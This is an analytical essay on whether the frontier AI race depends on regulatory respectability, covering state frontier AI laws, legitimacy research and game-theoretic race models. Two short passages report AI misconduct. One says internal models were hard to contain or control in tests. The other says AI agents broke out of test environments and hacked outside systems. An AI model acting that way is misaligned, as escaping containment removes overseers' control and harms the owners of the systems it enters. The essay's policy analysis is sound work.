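# Whether the Race to Build Frontier AI Depends on Regulatory Approval

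## The charge against weak AI rules and the premise it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. These companies are racing. Each develops more capable systems as fast as it can because its rivals are doing the same, even if safety suffers somewhat. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal whose signers include Nobel laureates and former heads of state, say this race puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Companies have pledged to name the level of risk they would find intolerable, but nothing stops a rival from setting that level too high or not setting one.

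Several US states have responded with incremental regulation, meaning rules that require disclosure, safety plans or incident reports but leave companies free to keep building. Some critics argue that such rules help the race along by making it look properly supervised. This argument, the legitimization charge, assumes that the race would slow without that respectability. If that assumption is wrong, a modest AI law may still be too weak to do much good, but the critics lose their reason for thinking it makes the race worse.

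### What the state laws require

Three states have laws aimed specifically at frontier AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026.

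The laws cover general-purpose models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they put the main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. *What is California’s AI safety law?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank Brookings, estimates that this covers five to eight companies. Each of them must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if it could lead to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in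 New York. Fines run up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations.

Illinois went further on one point, becoming the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirements for audits and published frameworks take effect in January 2028, and the rest of the Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, as does New York's law. There is little record yet of what these laws do in practice.

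None of the three laws limits how capable a model may be or requires a company to stop building. The nearest thing to a licence is a clause in the New York act that bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people to contact. The company also pays a share of the cost of running the scheme. The act gives officials no power to reject a filing because a model looks dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest revenue that brings a company under these duties. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed contains the same condition and the same penalty.

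Earlier bills and drafts were stricter. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to be able to shut a model down completely. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. SB 53 lost a requirement for independent audits as it moved through the legislature, which a California State Assembly committee analysis attributed to the need to address opponents' concerns. In New York, the version that first passed carried fines of $10 million and $30 million, ten times the final figures. AI companies lobbied over these laws, and CSIS concluded that the bills that succeeded were those that mirrored existing industry practice.

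New York's legislators said much the same in the act itself, finding that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. So the laws mostly require the biggest companies to do what they were already doing. This still matters, because a company can now be fined for ignoring its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. But critics worry that these companies can carry on much as before and also say that they comply with the law.

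### Who has made the charge

The best-known version of this charge comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had opposed it in the *New York Times* and called for a transparency standard instead. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, welcomed the opposition to the moratorium but distrusted his alternative. They warned of "weak regulation that serves to legitimize the AI industry's behavior" and judged it as harmful as no regulation.

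Their precedent was the regulation of facial recognition. In 2019, as campaigners called for bans on police use of the technology, several companies stopped resisting regulation and began to advertise their support for it. Washington state then passed a Microsoft-backed law with optional audits and consultation instead of the ban many advocates wanted.

In the AI Now article, Brennan and her co-authors rate weak regulation as no better than no regulation, but not as worse. Their main fear is a federal law that sets a low bar for disclosure and preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. They were defending state legislation, and they called disclosure rules "necessary, and urgent" though far from sufficient. They also want outright bans on the worst uses, testing before release and tougher antitrust enforcement. Nothing in the article suggests they would have told New York to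 pass no law at all. Nor do they claim that respectability makes companies train models faster, a premise needed to turn their warning into a charge about racing.

Connor Leahy, then head of the AI company Conjecture, and his co-author Gabriel Alfour, who signed with only his first name, came closer to adding that premise in 2023. They criticized "responsible scaling policies", which are voluntary promises by companies to add safeguards as their models grow more capable. They thought all progress toward artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at every kind of task, should already have stopped, and put the chance of everyone dying if it did not at more than 10%. They accused safety researchers who privately agreed of endorsing the policies in public anyway. They wrote that this sent the message that "there is an acceptable way to continue scaling", and that the policies were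 serving to "safety-wash" the race.

They offered their own experience as evidence. They said people had told them many times that most of the safety community did not want a halt, that Amodei had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme position, and that the companies that were racing used the same argument against them in meetings. This testimony from two campaigners gives some support to the idea that scaling policies made racing look acceptable to investors and politicians, but it doesn't show whether any company trained a model sooner as a result. Most replies on the forum where the essay appeared challenged the accusation of lying, and the causal claim got much less attention. One commenter observed that a person can want a $20 minimum wage and campaign for $15 without deceiving anybody.

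The 2023 criticism still matters because the voluntary policies were forerunners of the frameworks that state law now requires. If a policy that a company wrote voluntarily could make scaling look acceptable, a framework that it writes to comply with a statute presumably could too.

Groups that want a pause or a ban do not seem to press this point hard in 2026. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reports a statement with more than 1,000 signers that asks for a ban on building AI that could outthink people until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public supports it. Alongside its main demand, the campaign group PauseAI lists lesser measures, such as a ban on training with copyrighted material, because they would slow development a little, which suggests that it does not object to partial steps as such. *Existential AI safety needs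 an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a post asking for donations to the group, says there is no pause because politicians have heard the arguments but have no constituency of voters pushing them to act. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* comes closer by demanding that companies have no undue influence over the rules that govern them. But that is a complaint about who writes the rules, and a person could hold it while thinking respectability makes no difference to the speed of the race.

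Others see the same modesty as a strength. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The four steps

Spelled out, the legitimization charge is a chain:

1. Incremental rules give frontier companies respectability, the standing that comes when officials or the public regard their work as acceptable.
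2. Respectability supplies something that racing needs, such as investors' money, places to put data centres, or freedom from harsher laws.
3. Racing therefore goes faster, or further, than it otherwise would.
4. If lawmakers withheld the rules, racing would slow.

The first step has some support and can be granted for the sake of argument. CSIS writes of companies' part in "building legitimacy and trust", and Brookings expects that firms will routinely be asked for safety reports when they raise funds or sell to large customers. There is also evidence against it. On 3 September 2026 the lead sponsors of all three state laws accused the companies of rushing to build highly capable systems before solving the safety problems. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on the companies to immediately negotiate a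 common pace that outsiders can verify. A law is not much of an endorsement of the companies it covers when its own sponsors criticize them this way. Still, investors and voters may never read such a statement, and may well have heard that the industry now has rules.

The charge also depends on the remaining steps, and each can fail by itself. Companies may get their money and data centres because backers expect large profits, or because officials want to stay ahead of China, in which case they don't need respectability to race. Or respectability may help with something that wasn't slowing companies down. If a company is short of chips or electricity, easing another investor's worries about its reputation won't help it train its next model sooner.

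Even if respectability speeds up the race, withholding the laws slows it only if the respectability goes away too. The largest companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them, and they could keep doing so. Much also depends on what replaces the weak law. AI Now had a stronger law in mind, but by June 2025 the House of Representatives had voted for ten years without any state AI laws, and a critic who helps defeat a modest bill could end up with that instead.

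### Permission and respectability

"Regulatory approval" can mean permission to operate or an endorsement that attracts customers, and arguments about racing often confuse the two. A restaurant needs a permit to open, but customers come because of a neighbour's recommendation or the inspector's grade in the window. Some restaurants with permits have no customers, while a food stall can draw a long queue without a permit until an official closes it.

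A company has legal permission when the state does not forbid it to build, release or sell its system. Respectability is the good standing that attracts customers. Frontier companies could lawfully train models in California, New York and Illinois before the legislatures acted, and they still can if they complete the required paperwork, so the three laws gave them no new permission. If the laws gave them anything, it was respectability. Evidence that a company suffers when a government forbids it something does not show that it would suffer from losing respectability.

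Respectability can protect permission, because legislators who believe that an industry is supervised may feel less pressure to forbid anything. According to AI Now, this happened with facial recognition, where a soft law took the place of a ban. A critic who argues this way has to show that a ban, or something like it, was a real possibility and that the weak law prevented it.

### Stopping and slowing

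The critics need to show only that companies would race somewhat more slowly without the state laws. A defender of the laws might answer that companies would keep racing without them. That is very likely true, but the respectability the laws give companies could still speed them up.

The charge against weak AI rules holds only if the rules speed up the race enough to outweigh their benefits. In an invented example, companies reach a dangerous level of capability in 36 months with the state laws in place and would have taken 37 months without them. Researchers then have one month less to work on safety. But the laws may also have reduced the danger during those 36 months, perhaps because an incident report alerted officials in time or an auditor caught a company ignoring its own framework. If the laws reduced the danger by more than the extra month of safety work would have, they were worth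 passing even though they sped up the race. Nobody has measured either effect, and the comparison may come down to rough judgement.

How much weak rules would have to speed up the race to do net harm depends on how much good one thinks they do. Michael Dickens, in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, credits them with "small effects at the margin", and on that estimate even a slight push to the race could outweigh the benefit. But the lower a critic rates the laws, the harder it is to explain why they would reassure anyone. Investors and officials can read them too, and a statute that plainly asks for little more than companies were already doing should not impress them much. The charge holds only if the people whose confidence racing depends on think better of the laws than the critics do.

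## The view that frontier developers need official and public approval

On one view, a frontier developer needs the approval of the engineers it hires, its customers, its insurers, its investors, the politicians who could stop it and the towns where it wants to build. The argument is that none of them will deal for long with a company whose work they consider improper, so losing their approval will slow the developer down. Researchers who study organisations have worked on the general version of this idea since the 1970s, and some have tested it.

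### Legitimacy as a resource

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gave the field its most widely used definition of legitimacy. An organisation has legitimacy when people generally perceive or assume that its actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of their society. Suchman distinguished three kinds. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, as when a law firm accepts an AI company because the company's product saves the firm money. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the company is doing the right thing. Cognitive legitimacy belongs to organisations so familiar that nobody thinks to question them.

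Respectability mainly covers moral and cognitive legitimacy. A company can have little of either and still have plenty of pragmatic legitimacy, because people often pay for products from companies they distrust.

Two decades later, Suchman and three co-authors added regulatory legitimacy, which comes from conforming to official rules, in *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016). They also explained why a rule can reassure people who have never read it. Nobody has time to judge every organisation they deal with, so most people take most organisations for granted, often because a state agency or another influential body has checked them recently. Their example was a food company whose products shoppers buy without a thought, while inspectors visit from time to time. They acknowledged in a footnote that some prominent organisations may get only token scrutiny from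 their regulators.

Supporters of the legitimization charge can use this to answer the objection that investors and officials can see how little the state laws demand. Most of them will never look, and hearing that "the industry is regulated now" may be enough to reassure them.

Zimmerman and Zeitz (2002), in *Beyond survival*, argued that legitimacy is a resource that helps new ventures gain the other resources they need to grow, and that a venture can build it by its own actions. A new firm has no record, so lenders, suppliers and customers look for signs that it is sound. Zimmerman and Zeitz also proposed a threshold of legitimacy, below which a venture struggles to get resources and above which it gets them much more easily. Later researchers have mostly assumed that the threshold exists without measuring where it lies.

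The threshold matters a good deal for AI because the state laws put their main duties on companies with large revenues, which have presumably passed it already. More respectability might still help these companies, but the theory gives much less reason to expect a large effect for them than for a start-up with no customers.

### Tests on childcare centres and franchises

In 1991 Baum and Oliver published a study of childcare organisations in metropolitan Toronto between 1971 and 1987. They found that centres with institutional linkages, meaning formal ties to established bodies in the community, were less likely to fail. This advantage grew as competition intensified, and it also depended on how far outsiders saw the tie itself as legitimate.

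The link with competition fits the view well because frontier companies compete intensely. But a tie to a public body can bring a childcare centre subsidies or cheap premises as well as good standing, and either the financial help or the standing would help it stay open. California's law, by contrast, gives AI companies no money.

A study of franchising comes closer to the effect of registering with a regulator. Franchisors sell the right to open outlets under their name, and buyers risk large sums on a business they can't easily judge in advance. *Factors for New Franchise Success*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, uses yearly data from 1984 to 1995 on 53 characteristics of 157 companies, in 27 industries, that began franchising in the United States between 1981 and 1983. About a quarter of new franchise systems lasted twelve years. The successful ones were 22% more likely than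 the others to have registered with state authorities, which the article describes as a way for a franchisor to "show its legitimacy". They were also 11% more likely to have joined the industry's trade association, and as much as 26% more likely in the early years, before they had a reputation of their own.

The 22% is a correlation, and causation could run the other way, since a franchisor that is doing well expands into more states, including more of those that require registration. Registration also did more than improve a franchisor's image, because most of the states that required it allowed a franchisor to end a contract only for good cause. This gave people who bought from a registered franchisor legal protection against losing their outlet. The AI disclosure laws give a developer's customers no comparable protection.

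*New Firm Survival* used a much larger sample, 1,292 franchisors established between 1979 and 1996, and found that legitimacy helped explain which ones survived, even alongside economic explanations. So the general claim has decent support, at least for small and new organisations with nervous customers. Whether it carries over to frontier AI depends on what each group gives the companies and wants in return.

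### Recruits and staff

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rivals are eager to hire those who do. If researchers became ashamed of their company, it could lose them quickly. Regulation might help the company keep them by giving those who are uneasy reason to think that someone outside is monitoring its work.

Anthropic's early history suggests that respectability attracts staff. When researchers left OpenAI to start the company in 2021, they said they wanted to put safety first. People in the AI safety community encouraged engineers to apply, and wealthy allies invested. The careers-advice group 80,000 Hours has continued to recommend the company to talented engineers. If that support brought Anthropic people it couldn't otherwise have hired, respectability helped a new competitor enter the race. But that respectability came from peers who believed in the founders' intentions,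 at a time when no state had a frontier AI law.

More recent evidence shows that a law may do little to reassure insiders. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others said that training should stop. California's disclosure law had been in force since January, but it doesn't seem to have persuaded these employees that their work was under control. This is hardly surprising, since they know far more about the models than any published framework would tell them.

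A company could lose speed if enough of these employees refused to work or left. Axios reported doubts and arguments, which do not show that any company has slowed down. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would spare the public some risks, but a company could keep training stronger models privately and use them in its own research, with less need for anyone's approval. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

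Higher pay can also compete with people's moral objections to working for AI companies. *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, notes that AI companies have hired people away from the outside groups that evaluate them by offering more cash and equity. If people whose job was to find fault with the models will move for better pay, others probably will too.

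### Business and government customers

A bank that buys an AI system needs it to work, and the manager who chose it needs a defence if it fails. Deephouse and his co-authors recall the old saying that nobody ever lost a job by buying IBM. Official oversight could give a frontier company's customers some of the same protection, because a manager could tell the board that the supplier publishes a safety framework and faces fines for ignoring it.

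Nguyen offers the best recent evidence that buyers want something of this kind. In the think tank's discussions during 2026, executives from government, Wall Street, technology and other fields said they wanted assurances that AI was reliable, secure, confidential and safe. They wanted to show their boards, regulators and clients that they had the technology under control, and they thought this control would help remove barriers to using it. Nguyen proposes that Congress authorise a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body with legal power to set and enforce standards and certify independent evaluators. He thinks it would help restore legitimacy to AI development.

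If he is right, credible oversight would increase sales, which pay for the computing power that trains the next model, so regulation could plausibly speed up the race. But the executives wanted assurance about how systems behave, and a company may be unable to give that even if it publishes a framework and reports its incidents. An enforceable standard might satisfy them where a disclosure law would not. The federal government already runs a voluntary process for evaluating the cyber risks of advanced models. But according to Nguyen, it has revealed so little about the process that companies, Congress and the public struggle to judge whether it is any good, so the process can't reassure buyers much.

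The same article contains a reason to doubt that customers insist on approval. Companies and institutions continue to explore using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for high-stakes decisions. Most of those models come from China, and American regulators have not vouched for them. Buyers seem willing to at least try a useful, affordable system without official approval.

Governments are unusual customers because they can make official approval a condition of a contract. Deephouse and his co-authors describe how British Columbia granted access to its timber only to contractors who could show that they and their subcontractors met acceptable safety standards. A firm that failed lost the work, even if the public thought well of it. The US government could set similar conditions when it buys AI. Officials would then have power over a company's revenue because they could refuse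 to buy, but the company's general reputation would matter only to the extent that the contract rules took it into account.

### Insurers

An insurer has to estimate how often a product will cause losses and how large they could be. This is hard for frontier AI because insurers have little history to go on, one flawed model can harm many customers at once, and the worst losses could be enormous. A developer that can't get cover has to carry the risk itself, and its business customers may hesitate to use its models if their own policies exclude AI.

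In principle, regulation could give insurers the information they lack. Incident reports would create a record of what goes wrong, and underwriters could learn from an independent audit whether a company follows its own safety rules. If premiums then fell or cover became available, the developer could sell to more cautious customers.

Support for this channel comes more from reasoning than from evidence. The Illinois audits have not begun, so insurers cannot yet have used them to set prices. The effect could also be the opposite, because claimants can use a public record of incidents in lawsuits, and an insurer that learns more about a risk sometimes charges more for it. It is also unclear whether insurance constrains frontier developers, since the largest can absorb losses that would ruin a smaller firm.

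### Politicians and the social licence

Companies mostly need politicians to leave them alone. Deephouse and colleagues write that organisations with established legitimacy are free to pursue their activities largely unquestioned, while those whose legitimacy is disputed have less freedom and are watched more closely. In AI Now's account of facial recognition, a company gained that freedom by supporting regulation, and a mild law took the place of a ban.

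The idea of a social licence extends this from politicians to everyone else. An industry has a social licence while the public and the communities where it operates continue to accept it. A company can lose this acceptance even if it has every permit it needs. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI-at-Scale Hinges on Gaining a ‘Social License’*, written when facial recognition was the main controversy, distinguished the social licence from the economic licence that shareholders and executives grant and the legal licence that comes from permits and compliance. The article argued that lasting use of AI at scale requires all three. It also called for governments to pass laws with penalties as a step towards public trust, which is close to what critics of incremental regulation fear.

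One of its examples was Clearview AI, which had built a facial recognition database of more than 3 billion images taken from the internet. After the *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, many people called for a ban and the large social media platforms told it to stop. The article presents this as a consequence of lacking a social licence. Clearview lost some customers over the exposure, but it stayed in business and kept selling to American police forces, which found the product useful and mostly had no law against buying it.

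*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) applies the argument directly to frontier companies. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas and a fellow of the Abundance Institute, thinks their social licence is "already under strain". He points to growing opposition to data centres and widespread doubt that ordinary people will share in the gains. He warns that a mass movement against AI is possible if developers keep ignoring the problem, especially while a few people whom the public sees as out of touch control the technology.

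Frazier's remedy is a council of 100 randomly chosen citizens. After three months of training, they would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values a company trains its models to follow. Federal contracts could then require a company to adopt one of the three. Companies could refuse and forgo those contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so and thinks large private customers would also come to prefer the approved models.

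Frazier and the critics of weak rules both think that frontier AI needs public acceptance to continue as it is, but they disagree about whether to supply it. Frazier doesn't rely on acceptance alone, since his plan depends on federal money too. He also doubts that Congress could provide the legitimacy he wants, because so many Americans think poorly of it that they would reflexively challenge whatever it decided. If he is right, a law passed by unpopular politicians may confer less respectability than people who make the legitimization charge suppose.

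The events of 2026 partly fit the social licence argument. Nguyen writes that by September public mistrust of AI was at an all-time high and protesters had marched past the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 12 September the leaders of those three companies and SpaceX publicly agreed that the industry needed to "pace" development, slowing it so that oversight and safety could keep up. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. They would have had less reason to make such promises if they did not care about public approval.

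There were other reasons, though. AI agents had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside systems that summer, and company leaders may have been frightened by their own technology or hoped to head off a stricter law. Calling for slower development is also much easier than slowing it. *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* describes how organisations that try too hard to seem legitimate can look manipulative, and some critics already saw the companies' essays and pledges that way.

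The state laws didn't end the demand for stricter rules either. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, as Reason reported that November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The demand might have been even stronger without the state laws, but nobody can observe that.

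### The comparison with He Jiankui

Some people who want a pause conclude that the AI safety community should discredit company leaders, as scientists discredited He Jiankui, instead of treating them as well-meaning colleagues. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Researchers in China and abroad condemned the experiment within days. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Those who draw the comparison say AI companies are taking far greater risks and facing much milder criticism. They think company leaders who expected exposure to ruin them would avoid underhand tactics.

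Proponents of this view admit that public shaming has costs. Employees who fear disgrace may keep quiet about misconduct, and when pressure falls hardest on the most open companies, the others learn to disclose less.

The two cases also differ in more important ways. Chinese rules had barred the use of edited embryos for reproduction since 2003, so officials could punish He Jiankui without waiting for a new law, whereas frontier developers are mostly doing what the law allows. He worked with a small team and had few powerful backers, while the AI companies have rich investors, large staffs and government customers. No large market depended on edited babies, so scientists could condemn the work without giving up a product they used or a job they wanted, and they broadly agreed that it was wrong. AI researchers disagree about whether frontier development should stop, and many of them are paid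 to work on it.

But the scandal also helped to produce a firmer prohibition. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime in serious cases. Something similar could happen in AI if enough politicians turned against the companies. The companies would then slow down because they had lost legal permission, and their loss of respectability would be an indirect cause.

### From survival to speed

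The studies of childcare centres and franchises measured whether organisations stayed in business. The legitimization charge is about how quickly AI companies train their next models, and these companies are in no obvious danger of closing. Respectability could matter a great deal to whether an organisation survives while hardly affecting how quickly a company trains models.

The need for approval might even slow a company down if it has to earn that approval by proving its models are under control. Customers and employees who want such proof are asking for work that takes time, and OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. The critics' worry applies to approval that is easy to win, and there is little evidence that such approval sways anyone.

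Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns trust in AI generally among executives, employees and the public, and does not isolate the effect of a disclosure law. The best place to look for such an effect is among customers, because sales pay for computing power. Researchers would need to identify buyers who signed contracts because of SB 53 or a similar law, and then show that the extra revenue let a company train a model sooner than its existing money would have allowed.

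## The view that competition and national security drive racing without approval

Many people inside and outside the industry think frontier companies would race whether or not anyone approved. Each company fears that a rival will build a more capable system first, and governments have the same fear about other countries. A disclosure law creates neither fear, so on this view withholding one would not stop the race. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed a statement describing each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

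### A race between two teams

Economists and philosophers have built simple models of this pressure. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes one of the best known, in which several teams compete to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

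A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 0.8, team B has 0.5, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If A took complete precautions, its score would be −0.2. B could beat that by setting its own safety just below 0.7. B would then have almost a 70% chance of success, which is worth nearly 0.7 to B, while a safe victory for A is worth only 0.5 to B. So B would take the risk, and A would have to cut its precautions to stay ahead.

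A can stop cutting safety at a level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. To match that score, B would have to lower its safety to 0.3, and winning would then be worth 0.3 to it. Letting A win is also worth 0.3 to B, because A has a 60% chance of success and B values that success at 0.5. B has nothing to gain from going lower, so A wins the race with a 40% chance of disaster.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If B's capability were 0.7 instead, the chance of disaster would rise to 90%. The leader takes these risks even though it would prefer to be careful.

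Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the average risk of disaster when each team's capability is random. If capabilities range from 0 to 1 and enmity is 1, their formulas give a 67% risk with two teams and 83% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team risk to about 42%. They were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the two-team risk is 50% instead of 67%. This is a reason to worry about disclosure laws that is unrelated to respectability, because published reports might show companies how close their rivals are. But the companies already learn most of this from each other's products and test scores.

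These percentages are not forecasts, since the inputs are invented. The model shows which changes make a race more or less dangerous, and people seem to respond to some of the same pressures. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. They reacted to the opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Playing a game in a study is very different from running an AI company, but the participants did not need anyone's approval to cut corners.

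### When regulating a race helps

Making everyone careful does not always leave the competitors better off. *To regulate or not* (Han and colleagues, 2019) models teams that need a fixed number of steps to reach a large prize. A careful team spends resources on precautions and moves at normal speed, while a team that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster that would make it lose everything. In this model, a short race needs regulation only at intermediate levels of risk.

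Suppose the prize is so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters, and careless teams move 1.5 times as fast as careful ones. Two careful teams finish together and share the prize. Two careless teams also share it, but they finish sooner, so they earn 1.5 times as much per month if they avoid disaster. As long as the chance of disaster is below one in three, two careless teams do better on average than two careful ones.

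But a careless team facing a careful one gets the whole prize, so carelessness stays tempting at much higher risks. If its rival is equally likely to be careful or careless, a team does better by being careless until the chance of disaster reaches about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both teams would gain if both took precautions, yet each has a reason not to. A rule that forces them to be careful helps in that range. Below it, the rule delays the benefits for too little gain in safety, and above it the teams would be careful anyway. Han and his colleagues even found conditions in long races in which society would gain if teams took more risks.

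In the basic model, only the careless team suffers from a disaster it causes. A frontier AI accident could kill people who had no part in the race, so precautions would be worth requiring at risks far below 33%. The model's rule also does more than the state laws, because it makes teams take precautions they would not have chosen.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) suggests that competition doesn't always force companies to race. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to maximum speed. Racing prevails when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and a joint slowdown are stable, so neither firm gains by departing from whichever one they have settled on. Two firms with the same technology and incentives could therefore end up racing or slowing down, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster progress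 on safety makes a slowdown easier to sustain but doesn't rule out a race.

### Where respectability could enter

The model by Armstrong and his colleagues has no investors, customers or voters, so respectability has no direct role in the race it describes. This doesn't prove that respectability is irrelevant, because they left out nearly everything about real companies to keep the mathematics short.

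Respectability could still affect the race if it brings a company more staff and money, which would raise its capability. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on their model, describes capability as how quickly a firm could develop the technology given its talent, money and other resources. In the example with an enmity of 1, raising B's capability from 0.5 to 0.6 shrinks A's lead and increases the chance of disaster from 70% to 80%. Raising A's capability by the same amount would reduce the chance to 60%.

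A law that made all the largest companies look better by the same amount would not change A's lead, so it would not change the danger in the model. The companies might still finish the race sooner, as critics of weak rules fear, but the model doesn't include calendar time, so it can't be used to determine whether they would.

Han's approach comes closer to including respectability. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a version in which outsiders may discover that a team has ignored safety. Customers then refuse the team's products, and it earns nothing from them. Fear of this would give a company a reason to be careful. But the legitimization charge requires a company to gain customers because a regulator has given it a good reputation, and the model doesn't include that.

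### National security as a reason not to regulate

Competition between countries adds to the pressure and gives companies an argument to use with lawmakers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri traces how American and Chinese officials and companies present AI development as a contest that their country must not lose. He argues that this national-security framing has produced the "Regulation Sacrifice", his term for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win.

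His American examples come from government and industry. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing called "Winning the AI Race", he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. By then, President Trump had cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, calling its requirements onerous. When the new administration invited comments on its AI plans that March, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030 and said state AI laws could weaken national security. Google asked the federal government to preempt state laws on frontier models.

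Anthropic also framed AI development in terms of competition and national security. It supported the government's effort to strengthen American dominance in AI and urged officials to remove regulatory barriers to rapid deployment. Two years earlier, Dario Amodei had told Congress that pausing American development would give power to adversaries with different values. More recently, Anthropic wrote in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI.

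The resulting government policy was *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It presented technological dominance as a national-security necessity and proposed to speed up permits for data centres and remove rules that slowed development. It also said federal money for AI should not go to states with burdensome AI regulations, though states should remain free to pass prudent laws. The plan still supported some oversight, calling for the government to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons.

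Trump kept to this position in 2026 even after company leaders had begun asking for a slower pace. On 26 September he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to the "hoax" of climate change and said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. On 2 October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported both his rejection of working with China on AI safety and a voluntary accord with six companies. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

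Trump's refusal was partial. At their Washington summit in September, he and Xi had agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But such a channel doesn't limit AI development in either country.

Trump's reasoning also fits poorly with the race models. In Armstrong's example, a bigger lead lets the front-runner take more precautions, so a country that was far ahead could afford to slow down somewhat. The case for haste is stronger if the lead is small. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. He concludes that giving up safety to gain a few months makes no sense, because the advantage soon disappears. A government that fears losing might respond to the same figures by speeding up.

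Racing and official approval coexist in China, where companies need certain kinds of legal permission and still compete hard with American ones. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI dropped a proposal for blanket licensing before release, a change that Abiri links to Beijing's wish to support the industry. But the rules kept security assessments, strict content controls and a duty to register algorithms with the state.

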